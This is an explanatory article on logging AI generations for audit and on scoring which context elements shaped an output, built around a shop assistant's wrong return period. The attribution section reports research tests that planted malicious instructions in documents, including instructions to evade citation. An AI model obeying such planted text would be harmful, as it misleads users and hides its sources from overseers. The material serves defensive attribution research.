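# Telemetry and Audit Logging for Generative AI: Tracing Outputs to Their Context and Tracking Behaviour Across Model Updates

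## What a log of an AI generation is and what it is used for

Telemetry and audit logging for generative AI means recording an AI model's inputs and outputs, along with the version of the surrounding system in use. Organisations that run chatbots, coding assistants and other AI agents keep these records privately. They use them to find out why a model gave a particular answer, to check whether a fault persists after a change of model, and to answer questions from auditors, regulators and courts. Most of the tools come from software engineering, where logs of requests and errors have long been standard. Generative AI is harder to trace than conventional software because a language model's answer depends on text that the application assembles for one request and may then discard, whereas a conventional program follows written rules that an engineer can inspect afterwards.

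Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI assistant whether they can still return boots they bought six weeks ago. The shop's policy allows returns for 30 days, but the assistant replies that the return period is 60 days, so there is still time. Nothing in the visible conversation shows why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

### How a generation comes about

Before the model produces anything, the application assembles its context: everything the model receives for one generation. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context in the same way, as a set of tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model works with. Each separable part of the context is a context element. In the shop's case there are four:

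- the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that the shop wrote for every conversation;
- a passage from the current returns policy, with the 30-day limit, which the application found by searching the shop's documents;
- a memory entry, saved last spring from an earlier chat with the same customer, which contains the customer's name, a foot injury that makes shoes hard to fit, and the return period at that time, 60 days;
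- the customer's question.

Other systems give the model more context. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) also includes the definitions of the tools a model can call and the current state of the user or the world. The context also contains earlier turns of the conversation and the results of tool calls, such as the purchase date that an order lookup returns.

The customer typed only one of the shop's four elements and cannot see the other three. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) distinguishes explicit input, which is what the user types, from implicit context, such as stored memories, earlier retrievals and the status of tools. Applications display the conversation because that is what the user wants. They leave out the rest because it is there to help produce the response, and a company may also have commercial reasons to keep its instructions private.

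The conversation on the user's screen can differ from the one in the model's context. Anthropic describes a technique called compaction, in which the application has the model summarise a long conversation as it approaches the context limit, then starts a fresh context from the summary. The user can still scroll through every message while the model works from the summary. A saved chat transcript is therefore a poor substitute for a saved context. Memory creates another difference, because notes stored outside the context return to it in later sessions. For example, a note of a 60-day rule can return after the policy it came from has ended.

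Once the context is complete, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is a setting called temperature, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy version for a refund desk with only four candidates: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1 the probabilities come to 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the leading candidate to 86.9%, and raising it to 2 cuts that candidate to 45.3%.

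The software then samples a token by drawing a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. Each token occupies a stretch of that interval as long as its probability, and the software picks the token whose stretch contains the number. It adds that token to the end of the context, the model calculates a new set of scores, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. When the shop's assistant has produced "You can return them within", the policy passage makes "30" more likely as the next token and the memory entry makes "60" more likely, so a single draw can determine which number the customer is told.

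An agent is a system that uses a model to take actions as well as to write. It adds a second loop around this one, in which the application reads the model's output as an instruction, carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) describes such a context as repeatedly assembled, modified and compressed while the agent works. One customer question can therefore lead to several generations, each with a different context, and the error may enter at any of them.

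### Why the same question can get different answers

Sampling is the obvious source of variation, and at ordinary settings the variation is large. In a small test of two older models, *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) found that almost every repeat of a prompt at temperature 0.7 gave a new answer, though it counted any change in wording as a difference. Operators who want repeatable answers set the temperature to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so software treats this setting as a special case and always takes the highest-scoring token. Without a random draw, the same context should give the same answer every time.

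In practice, rerunning a prompt often does not reproduce the original output, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 runs of the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large open model at that setting produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

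The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore change the last digits of the token scores. This is usually harmless, but if the two leading tokens are almost tied, it can swap them, and every later token then builds on a different text.

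Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a model's preferred next token. They ran a small model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared its preferences at 32,640 points. The preference changed at 62 of them (0.19%), always where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the text alone twice produced no changes, which shows that batching caused the difference. Even a low rate per token can affect many answers, because an answer contains many tokens and one changed token can alter the rest. On grade-school maths problems, with a coarser number format, 53.8% of answers differed in at least one token between the two conditions before the researchers applied a remedy. The effect disappeared at some text lengths, so an operator who tested only at one of those lengths would wrongly conclude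 that the system was repeatable.

When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add in a fixed order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions came out identical. However, a test workload that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the better of two fixed-order versions. Whoever runs the server can choose to accept the slowdown, but a shop that buys access to a model from a provider generally does not have that choice. Fixing the seed of the random number generator does not help, because the generator is not the source of the difference.

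Often the more ordinary explanation is that the context changed while the question stayed the same. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieval, memory, prompt assembly, available tools, live databases and web pages among the things that can change between two runs that look identical from outside. If the shop's memory system leaves out last spring's entry tomorrow, the model will receive different input even though the customer types the same question.

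This means that anyone investigating the boots case cannot rely on asking the question again. A correct answer on the second try may mean that someone has fixed the fault, that random sampling produced a different answer, or that the memory entry was not retrieved. Telling these apart requires a record of the original context.

### Telemetry, traces and audit logs

Telemetry is the stream of measurements and events that a running system emits so that its operators can observe and debug it. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that supplies common standards for this data, and its *Observability primer* divides the data into logs, metrics and traces. A log here is a timestamped message, and a metric is a number aggregated over time, such as an error rate. A trace records one whole request, and a span records one timed step within it. For the customer's question, the trace runs from the message's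 arrival to the reply's delivery, with separate spans for the memory lookup, the policy search and the call to the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a specification still marked as in development, defines separate spans for model calls, retrievals and tool executions so that software from different makers can describe them in the same way.

An audit log is a protected record that lets someone establish later what the system did and why. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives one sense of *audit log* as "a record providing documentary evidence of specific events". It defines the closely related term *audit trail* more strictly, as a record sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine what happened. Engineers investigating a slow response can work with a sample of requests, shorten long texts and delete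 everything after a few weeks. Treating a record meant as evidence this way removes much of its value, because a missing request may be the one in dispute.

The two also tend to be kept in different places. According to *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the tracing products AI developers use typically cover a single application, while corporate audit logs gather events from many tools without linking them. Neither by itself connects a wrong sentence to the steps that produced it.

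Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, use a hypothetical bank to show how logs can serve as evidence. The bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, prompt templates and sampling settings were in use, how far the rollout had gone, who approved it and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. They argue that in many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They propose a chronological, tamper-evident record that stores approvals and waivers alongside the technical events.

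The shop would need more than that list. The assistant gave the wrong period because of a note about one customer, and its model, prompt template and approvals could all have been in order. An investigator needs both the configuration and the context of the particular output. The generation record for an output is the log entry, or linked set of entries, that brings the two together.

### What the records are for

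The shop first wants to know which context element caused the error. In the generation record, "60 days" appears only in the memory entry. This is strong circumstantial evidence but not proof, since the model may also have picked up 60-day return periods from its training data. A stronger test is to remove the entry and measure what changes, which is also one basis for scoring each element's contribution. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) points out that each generated token becomes input for the tokens that follow. If the assistant had opened with "Good news, you still have time", those words would have made "60" more likely than "30". Explaining the number is therefore a separate question from explaining the whole reply, and the two may have different answers.

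Suppose the shop corrects the entry and adds an instruction that current policy overrides stored notes. Two months later, its provider releases a new model. The shop can check whether the fix still works by giving the new model the saved context from the old case. Because answers vary from run to run, one run is weak evidence, so the shop has to compare failure rates over many runs and many cases. It also needs to know what else changed at the same time, since a revised prompt, a rebuilt search index or different sampling settings can bring back an old error or hide one even when the model stays the same.

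The customer, meanwhile, may have kept the boots for another two weeks because of the answer and then complained. The shop may then have to show its records to an auditor or a court. An engineer inside the company can work with an incomplete record by filling the gaps from memory, but an outsider has reason to ask whether the record is complete, whether anyone edited it after the complaint arrived, and whether the shop selected the favourable parts. The outsider may also have no right to see everything in it.

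### The conflict between explanation and privacy

The content that explains an output often also identifies a person, because applications give a model personal details so that those details will influence its answers. For example, the memory entry that explains the wrong answer also holds the customer's name and a fact about the customer's health.

OpenTelemetry's specification resolves the conflict in favour of privacy by default. It treats instructions, user messages and model outputs as sensitive, and advises toolmakers not to capture them unless the operator opts in. Under that default, the shop would know which model answered each call, how long it took and how many tokens went in and out, but would have no copy of the text with the 60 days in it. An operator who opts in can write the full content into the trace, which suits test environments, or keep the content in a separate store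 and put only a reference in the trace. The specification recommends the separate store for production systems that handle sensitive data, since the operator can then give engineers the timings and restrict the conversations to fewer people.

A separate store limits who can read the log, but someone still has to open the entry to explain the error. In this case, the name and the injury could be removed first, because the note would still contain the outdated return period, which fully explains the error. But if the assistant had extended the period out of consideration for the injury, removing that detail would hide the cause from the investigator.

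## What to record for each generation

The shop can trace the 60-day answer only if its application saved the context, so someone has to choose the fields of the generation record before anything goes wrong. In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. They place it under design and development, next to limits on what an agent can access, rather than under operation and monitoring. That placement makes sense because an operator can't go back and capture context that the application never saved.

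### The prompt, the model and its settings

An application usually builds its prompt from a template with gaps for the customer's name, the retrieved passages and other details. The rendered prompt, which is the template with the gaps filled in, is the most valuable field in the record because it holds everything the application sent. For a chat model, software then adds markers between the instructions and each speaker's turn and converts the text into token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens in the model's vocabulary. Token IDs are the most exact record, since two prompts that look identical on screen can differ in an invisible character. A company that runs its own model can store them, but one that buys access from a provider may never see the final sequence, so its best substitute is an exact copy of the request it sent.

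The template's version number helps the shop find other affected conversations. If a faulty sentence in version 12 had caused the 60-day answer, the shop could list every reply that used version 12 and contact those customers without reading their conversations.

The record needs both the model name the application requested and the one the provider returned, because applications often request a general name and the provider decides which dated version answers. In *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, by the database company Greptime, a request for "gpt-4o-mini" gets a response from "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". Recording both names lets a company date a model change from its own log. Some changes don't alter the returned name, so some providers also return a fingerprint of the serving set-up. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider field may not name the company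 whose model answered, because many companies offer models through an interface in OpenAI's format.

Each record should include the sampling settings so that a tester can rerun the case under the same conditions. A change of temperature alone can make an error more or less frequent. If the application omits a setting, the provider's default applies, and the log should record the omission because the provider may later change that default. It should also include any seed, although reusing the seed does not guarantee the same output.

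### Retrieved passages and memory entries

Many applications search their documents with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares the question's list with the lists for the stored passages and returns the passages with the highest similarity scores. The record should include an identifier, the document's version and the score for each returned passage.

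Retrieval scores show how close other passages came to being selected. Suppose the current policy scored 0.84, an archived policy with the 60-day rule scored 0.83, and the application kept only the top result. A slightly different question could retrieve the archived policy, but the shop would notice this risk only if it also logged the runner-up. The embedding model's version matters because different models score on different scales, so scores from before and after a model change are not comparable. The new model may also retrieve different passages for the same question.

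The access filter is the rule that limits a search to documents the user may see. Without a record of it, an investigator cannot tell whether the search ranked a missing document too low or never considered it. If someone had mislabelled the returns policy as staff-only, the assistant would have answered from the memory entry alone, and the shop would need to correct the label rather than adjust the search.

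The log should record writes to memory as well as reads. If the assistant had saved a new note after the boots conversation, such as "customer has 60 days to return boots", correcting last spring's entry would leave a second copy of the error. The shop could find that copy if the log linked each memory entry to the generation that created it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats "remembered" as a separate state of information, because moving information into memory raises new questions about its source, its accuracy and how long an organisation may keep it. The 60-day rule moved last spring from a policy that the shop maintained into a memory note that nobody kept up to date.

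### Tools, output and what happens afterwards

For a tool call, the record should contain the tool definition the model received, the arguments it supplied and the result returned. These help locate the fault. The arguments show whether the model looked up the wrong order number. If the number was right but the purchase date came back wrong, the fault is in the order system. A misleading tool definition can also explain why the model called the wrong tool or none at all.

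Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but providers often withhold this text or return only a summary. Where the text is available, it can suggest which context element to examine first. It does not prove the cause, since it may not match what determined the answer.

The output field should hold both the text the model produced and the text the customer saw, because filters may block or alter a reply. For each filter, the log should record the version, the decision and any score behind it. Suppose the shop adds a filter that replaces return periods with a link to the policy page. The model could go on producing "60 days" for months without anyone noticing, and the error would reappear as soon as someone removed the filter. If the log held only the delivered text, the model would seem to have started making the error again.

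User feedback can arrive weeks after a reply, so it needs to be recorded with that reply's identifier. An absence of complaints is weak evidence that replies were correct. For example, a customer who is wrongly told that the return period is longer than expected has no reason to object until the shop refuses the return.

With these fields, the record of the boots reply might look like this:

| Field | Recorded value |
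|---|---|
| Time and identifiers | 9 September, 14:02; trace b81e, reply 5520 |
| Prompt template | Returns chat, version 12 |
| Rendered prompt | Full text in a restricted store |
| Model | Requested by general name; served by the version dated 3 June |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7; no seed |
| Retrieved passage | Returns policy, version 7, passage 3: "30 days"; score 0.84 |
| Search | Customer-visible documents only; embedding model version 2 |
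| Memory read | Entry 418, version 1, saved 14 April: name, foot injury, "60 days" |
| Memory written | None |
| Tools | None |
| Reasoning | Unavailable from the provider |
| Output | Return period of 60 days, so still time to return the boots |
| Filter | Version 4, no changes |
| Feedback | Complaint, 23 September |

A simple program could search other records for the same conflict between passage and memory entry, and find customers who have not yet complained.

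### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's conventions supply common names for many of these fields. They include spans for model calls, retrievals, tool executions and creating embeddings. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating and running an agent, with the agent's name, identifier and version. By August 2026 the conventions also covered planning and memory operations, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

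Greptime uses a customer-support agent to show how the spans fit together. The agent's span contains a model call, a query to an order database and a second model call. The first call has 1,523 input tokens. The second has 2,841, of which 1,523 came from the provider's cache, a temporary store of text that the model has already processed. The second call therefore probably reused the whole first prompt and added 1,318 tokens. An engineer can see this growth from the token counts without reading the conversation, but cannot tell from them whether the added text included a return period.

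A company that uses several providers needs to check how each one counts tokens. OpenAI's input count includes cached tokens, while Anthropic's excludes them (Holloran, 2026, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*). Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, the recorded count should include them. If the company copied Anthropic's figure directly, a cached prompt would appear to have shrunk, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that part of the context was missing.

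The data on a span is stored as attributes, and the conventions require only two on every model-call span, the operation and the provider. The span should also include the requested model, the conversation identifier and the seed when these are available. The served model, the other sampling settings and the token counts are recommended. Instructions, messages, tool definitions, tool arguments and results, search queries and lists of retrieved documents are all opt-in. Each retrieved document's entry should have at least an identifier and a score. The conventions don't mention the document's version or the access filter, so an organisation that records every opt-in attribute could still lack both.

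Besides privacy, one reason to make content opt-in is that a long prompt may exceed a logging system's limit for one attribute. Storing every prompt also costs money. Holloran adds that a company's tracing vendor may have looser access controls than the company's own database.

Operators turn on content capture with a setting, which Holloran says defaults to "NO_CONTENT". In May Greptime gave the setting a slightly different name and the value "true". Operators should therefore check that content is still arriving after an upgrade, since an outdated setting could stop the capture without an error message. Some tools can also shorten long messages while leaving the record's structure intact. A shortened prompt may look complete, so the record needs a mark wherever software has cut something.

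#### Whether the conventions are stable

In April 2026 the project's own pages marked the conventions as "Development", which means that names and structures can still change. In June the project moved the conventions to a separate repository, and its notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, gives only the new location. Wang found no official release there on 21 August, and Holloran found everything in it still marked "Development" on 4 December. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, wrongly reported in June that the project had released a stable version. Shah's sample code also uses the attribute `gen_ai.system`, which the project had already replaced in version 1.37, as Greptime's history of the conventions shows.

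Companies are adopting the conventions anyway. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic began a public test of trace export in OpenTelemetry's format. OpenTelemetry is testing AI agents that write logging code to follow the conventions, and engineers review the results, according to its *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026).

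The main risk for a log kept for years is that field names change partway through. OpenTelemetry tells makers of older tools to keep emitting the old names unless the operator chooses otherwise, so two applications in one company may use different names for the same field. A search for only the new name would miss the older records, so a fault could seem to begin on the day of an upgrade. Storing the version of the naming conventions with each record lets an analyst match old names to new ones.

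### How much content to keep

An operator can record metadata only, add hashes and pointers to the metadata, or keep the full content. A pointer is an identifier for text in another store, such as "returns policy, passage 3". A hash is a short code calculated from a text. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, and there is no known practical way to construct two different texts with the same code.

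| Question | Metadata only | With hashes and pointers | Full content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model answered, and with what settings? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did two replies use the same instructions? | Only if the template has a reliable version number | Yes, by comparing hashes | Yes |
| Which element contained "60 days"? | No | Yes, if the original text still exists | Yes |
| Can a tester give the same context to a new model? | No | Yes, if every part still exists | Yes |
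| Can someone with only the log read about the injury? | No | No | Yes |

#### When the document behind a pointer changes

A pointer fails if the text it refers to changes. Suppose the shop logs "memory entry 418" and then, after the complaint, corrects that entry to 30 days. An auditor who follows the pointer finds 30 days in both the policy and the memory entry. The correction has erased the evidence of what caused the 60-day answer, which now looks like a hallucination. The same problem arises when someone edits a document or rebuilds the search index. If an engineer divides the policy into shorter passages, "passage 3" may refer to a different paragraph. The shop can avoid this by storing every version under its own identifier and never overwriting one.

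An auditor could detect the change from a hash of the original entry, because the corrected text has a different hash. But the auditor could not recover the original text from the hash, so hashes and pointers together are useful only while the store keeps the old versions.

#### Confirming a rebuilt prompt

Hashes also let an investigator confirm that a rebuilt prompt is correct. When the application sends the prompt, it logs a hash of the exact text. Later, the investigator fetches template version 12, version 1 of the memory entry, the policy passage and the customer's question, combines them with the same software and hashes the result. If the two hashes match, the rebuilt prompt is identical to the original, including the spaces. If they differ, something in the rebuilt prompt is wrong, and separate hashes for each element let the investigator check them one at a time. If all the elements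 match but the whole does not, the difference lies in their order, in the template or in something that the software inserted at the time, such as the date. The record should therefore include inserted values too.

The application has to calculate the hash before anyone redacts the text. OpenTelemetry lets operators use their own code to modify messages before the logging software stores them, for example to remove names. A hash of the redacted version would show only that the redacted version is intact. A hash of the original creates a smaller privacy problem, since someone who suspects what a short text contained can hash each guess and compare the hashes. Including a secret key in the calculation means that only people with the key can test guesses this way.

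#### Storing the text

Full content answers the most questions, but it takes up a surprising amount of space when an agent works in many steps. Each model call receives the earlier messages again. If every step adds *k* tokens, saving the whole prompt at each of *n* calls stores

*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens. With 20 calls that each add 1,000 tokens, the log holds 210,000 tokens, although only 20,000 are distinct. The operator can avoid the repetition by storing each element once and giving each call an ordered list of hashes that identify its elements.

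Storing the text apart from the trace can break the link between a prompt and its reply. Tracing systems often discard some traces to save money, but OpenTelemetry recommends that the upload code run whether or not the system keeps the trace. If the only pointer to a saved prompt is in a discarded trace, nobody can connect that prompt to a reply. An audit log therefore needs its own index of replies and stored texts, separate from the sampled traces. In April OpenTelemetry still listed a common way of recording these pointers as future work, so the shop would have to design its own.

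### Delegation, oversight and repair

Almost every field so far describes something that software did. According to a 2026 argument, logs of system events therefore have an "interaction-trace gap": they miss who delegated a task to whom, how a person checked the work, and how people corrected a mistake. Suppose a clerk at the shop had noticed the 60-day figure in another customer's chat in August and telephoned that customer with the correct period. The trace of the chat would show a normal, successful conversation, and the shop would have no sign that the assistant had already made the error once or that a member of staff knew about it.

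The gap comes partly from where a company collects its logs. Many companies route their model calls through a gateway, a server that controls and records the traffic. Wang notes that a gateway misses planning, retrieval and tool use inside the application. The software that runs the agent can record some of what the gateway misses, including requests for human approval. For delegation, Darapaneni and colleagues propose a "decision–action lineage", a chain of records from the source data to the effects of an action, with one entry for each handoff between agents.

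Oversight is harder to record. A log can show that a supervisor approved a refund at 15:10, but not whether the supervisor read the policy first. Bengio and colleagues list human oversight and auditability as separate principles, and oversight can be poor even when every approval is logged. The shop could try to gather more evidence by tracking how long supervisors keep a page open, though this would not establish that they had read it, or by recording their telephone calls. Either would put staff under surveillance, and recorded calls would add more of the customers' personal details to the log.

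The argument is right about what event logs leave out, but it supports adding a few entries better than it supports recording everything people do. A handoff entry can record who delegated the task and what the recipient had permission to do. For an approval, the shop can log the decision and a pointer to the text on the supervisor's screen, which adds little data because the store already holds that text. A correction needs only a short note with the identifier of the faulty reply. If the clerk had left one in August, the shop could have searched its memory entries for other 60-day notes and corrected the boots customer's note before the September conversation.

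## Measuring which parts of the context shaped an output

An analyst can test whether the memory entry caused the 60-day answer by removing the entry from the context and measuring how the probability of the reply changes. Context attribution methods use such measurements to score each context element.

### Causing a statement and supporting it

*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a model to make a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports the statement. Ordinary citations are corroborative. In the boots case, both kinds of attribution would probably identify the memory entry, which is the only support for a 60-day period and the likely cause of the error.

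A passage can influence a reply without supporting it. Suppose there had been no memory entry, and the model had misapplied a passage that gives customers 60 days to return faulty goods. A search for supporting text would find nothing, because nothing in the context allows 60 days for boots that the customer no longer wants. A contributive method would point to the passage on faulty goods, which the shop could then reword. A passage can also support a correct reply without having influenced it, if the model would have given the same reply anyway.

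The simplest approach is to ask the model which passages it used. The model generates this citation just as it generated the original reply, so the citation can be wrong for the same reasons. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on long documents containing planted instructions that dictated a wrong answer. A small Llama model cited only 16% to 22% of the planted passages. The larger GPT-4o cited 54% to 66%, but this fell to between 33% and 40% when the planted text also told the model not to cite it. An outdated memory note contains no such instruction, but the shop would still need a method that does not depend on the model's own citations.

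### Removing elements and measuring the effect

After an ablation, which removes one or more context elements, the analyst gives the model the altered context followed by the original reply and multiplies together the probabilities the model assigns to each token in that reply. This takes one forward pass, meaning one run of the model's calculations over a text, and the model does not need to write a new reply. To explain only part of a reply, such as "60 days", the analyst leaves the earlier words of the reply in place and multiplies only the probabilities of the tokens in that part.

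Suppose the shop does this for the boots reply, keeping the system prompt and the customer's question throughout:

| Elements left in the context | Probability of "60 days" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and memory entry | 0.90 | +2.20 |
| Policy only | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| Memory entry only | 0.95 | +2.94 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.20 |

The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. Logits can take any value, so they are easier to model as a sum of separate effects than probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. The memory entry raises the logit by 5.14 whether or not the policy is present, which multiplies the odds of the wrong answer, "60 days", by 171. The policy lowers the logit by 0.75, which roughly halves those odds but is far too little to offset the memory entry. The table also shows that about one reply in 20 would still contain the wrong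 period if the entry were deleted.

Two elements have only four combinations, so the analyst can test them all. A context with 98 sentences has 2⁹⁸ combinations. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, estimates the scores from a small random sample:

1. Divide the context into *d* sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw *n* random ablations, keeping or removing each source with probability one half. Write each ablation as a list *v* of ones (kept) and zeros (removed).
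3. For each ablation, calculate the probability *f*(*v*) of the original statement.
4. Convert each probability to a logit, *g*(*v*) = ln(*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))).
5. Fit a linear formula, *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*d*v*d, to the logits. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, minimises the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to |*w*₁| + … + |*w*d|.
6. Use the weights *w* as the scores.

The penalty sets the weights of unimportant sources to zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If *k* of the *d* sources matter, the number of ablations needed grows as *k* log *d*, so a much longer context needs only slightly more. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues obtained an accurate formula for a context of 98 sentences from 32 ablations. Attribution then takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the reply, although the ablations can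 run in parallel and be reused for every statement in the reply. For the boots reply, fitting all four rows without the penalty gives exactly the scores above, +5.14 and −0.75.

Removing part of the context can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which one sentence places John in Boston, the next places Charlie in New York, and a third says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. The shop can reduce this problem by treating the whole memory entry as one source, but then the score won't show whether the return period or the foot injury mattered.

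### Checking the scores

Nobody has an independent list of what really caused a reply, so researchers check whether the scores predict the effect of removing text. The top-*k* log-probability drop measures what happens when the *k* highest-scoring sources are gone:

drop = ln *p*(reply | full context) − ln *p*(reply | context without the top *k*).

A larger drop means the method found sources with more influence on the output. For the boots statement, removing the memory entry gives a drop of ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89. Removing the policy as well gives a drop of only 2.20, because the policy was making the error less likely.

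The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. The analyst draws new random ablations and adds up the scores of the sources that each one keeps. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the reply's actual probabilities under the same ablations. It equals 1 if the sums rank the ablations in the same order as the probabilities do, and is near 0 if they do no better than chance.

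Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied both measures to two small models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering question answering and news summaries. ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat every alternative they tried, including text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. A simpler method, which averages the model's attention weights, did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. A company should therefore test an attribution method on the model it uses.

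### Duplicate sources

The most direct score comes from leave-one-out: remove one element, measure the drop in the reply's log-probability, put the element back and move on to the next. A context with *n* elements needs *n* + 1 passes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, made this far cheaper with a few shortcuts:

- They reuse the model's calculations for all the text before the removed element, which theoretically halves the work and in practice made it about 1.6 times as fast.
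- They remove whole paragraphs first and examine single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. The effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' effects.
- They calculate the scores with a smaller model from the same family. Scores from a model with 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88.

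Together, AttriBoT's techniques made attribution more than 300 times faster, so it took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the reply. At that speed, a shop could score every reply, including those nobody has complained about. But AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, which fails when two elements contain the same information.

Suppose the assistant had saved a second note with the 60-day period, so that the context contains two copies of the error. The probability of "60 days" is 0.90 with both copies, 0.88 with either one and 0.05 with neither. Leave-one-out gives each copy a score of only 0.20, the drop in the logit when that copy is removed, because the other copy still produces the error. An analyst might therefore conclude that neither copy mattered.

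The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, avoids this. It adds the elements to an empty context one at a time and averages each element's effect over all possible orders. The first copy to arrive raises the logit by 4.94 and the second by 0.20. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each scores (4.94 + 0.20) / 2 = 2.57. The two scores add up to 5.14, the full effect of both copies. For *n* elements in a set *T*, the Shapley value of element *i* is

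*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*R* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*R*)],

where the sum runs over every subset *R* of *T* that does not contain *i*, and *v*(*R*) is the value being explained, here the logit, when the context contains only *R*.

Without the penalty, ContextCite's linear fit to all the combinations would also give each copy 2.57, but the formula would predict the wrong probabilities, such as 0.69 for a context with one copy, when the true figure is 0.88. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected linearity to fail in such cases and suggested holding out a few ablations to check the fit, for example with the LDS. The LDS would not reveal the problem here, because the formula still ranks the contexts correctly. The analyst would have to compare the predicted probabilities with the actual ones.

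Attribution becomes less reliable as the number of copies increases. With five copies, a random ablation removes all of them only once in 32 times on average. A sample of 32 ablations has a 36% chance of containing no such case, and the real cause could then receive an attribution score near zero.

#### Searching long contexts

Computing exact Shapley values requires scoring every subset of passages, which is impractical for long contexts. TracLLM, developed by Wang and colleagues, avoids this by dividing the context into groups of passages, scoring each group and keeping the few that score highest. It then splits those groups in half and repeats the process until each remaining group is a single passage. To improve the ranking, it averages only the largest 20% of each group's effects and takes the highest score from several scoring methods. These scores no longer add up to the total effect,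 so TracLLM is better for finding the responsible passages than for measuring how much each contributed.

Wang and colleagues tested leave-one-out and TracLLM on documents averaging about 10,600 to 18,400 words, with the same malicious instruction planted five times in each. Leave-one-out found 13% to 18% of the passages containing the instruction, while TracLLM found 77% to 84%. TracLLM took 6 to 11 minutes per reply on research hardware, which is acceptable for examining a disputed reply but too slow for every conversation.

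A much simpler test, which gives the model each passage alone and measures the probability of the reply, did almost as well. It found 77% to 83% of the planted passages in about five seconds. It worked because each planted instruction could produce the wrong answer by itself, but it does poorly when the answer requires two passages. If the memory entry said only that the customer is a gold member, and a policy passage gave gold members 60 days, neither would produce "60 days" alone. Wang and colleagues tested a comparable case by planting two texts in separate passages, one stating Bob's favourite phrase and the other telling the model to output that phrase. Testing each passage alone found 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%.

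### Attention as a shortcut

Most of these methods are slow because they run the model again for each altered context. Attention weights are a possible substitute that the model already computes as it writes. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head's weights determine how much every earlier token feeds into the current one. An element with high weights may have had more influence, but the heads have different functions, and many attend to text that has little to do with the answer.

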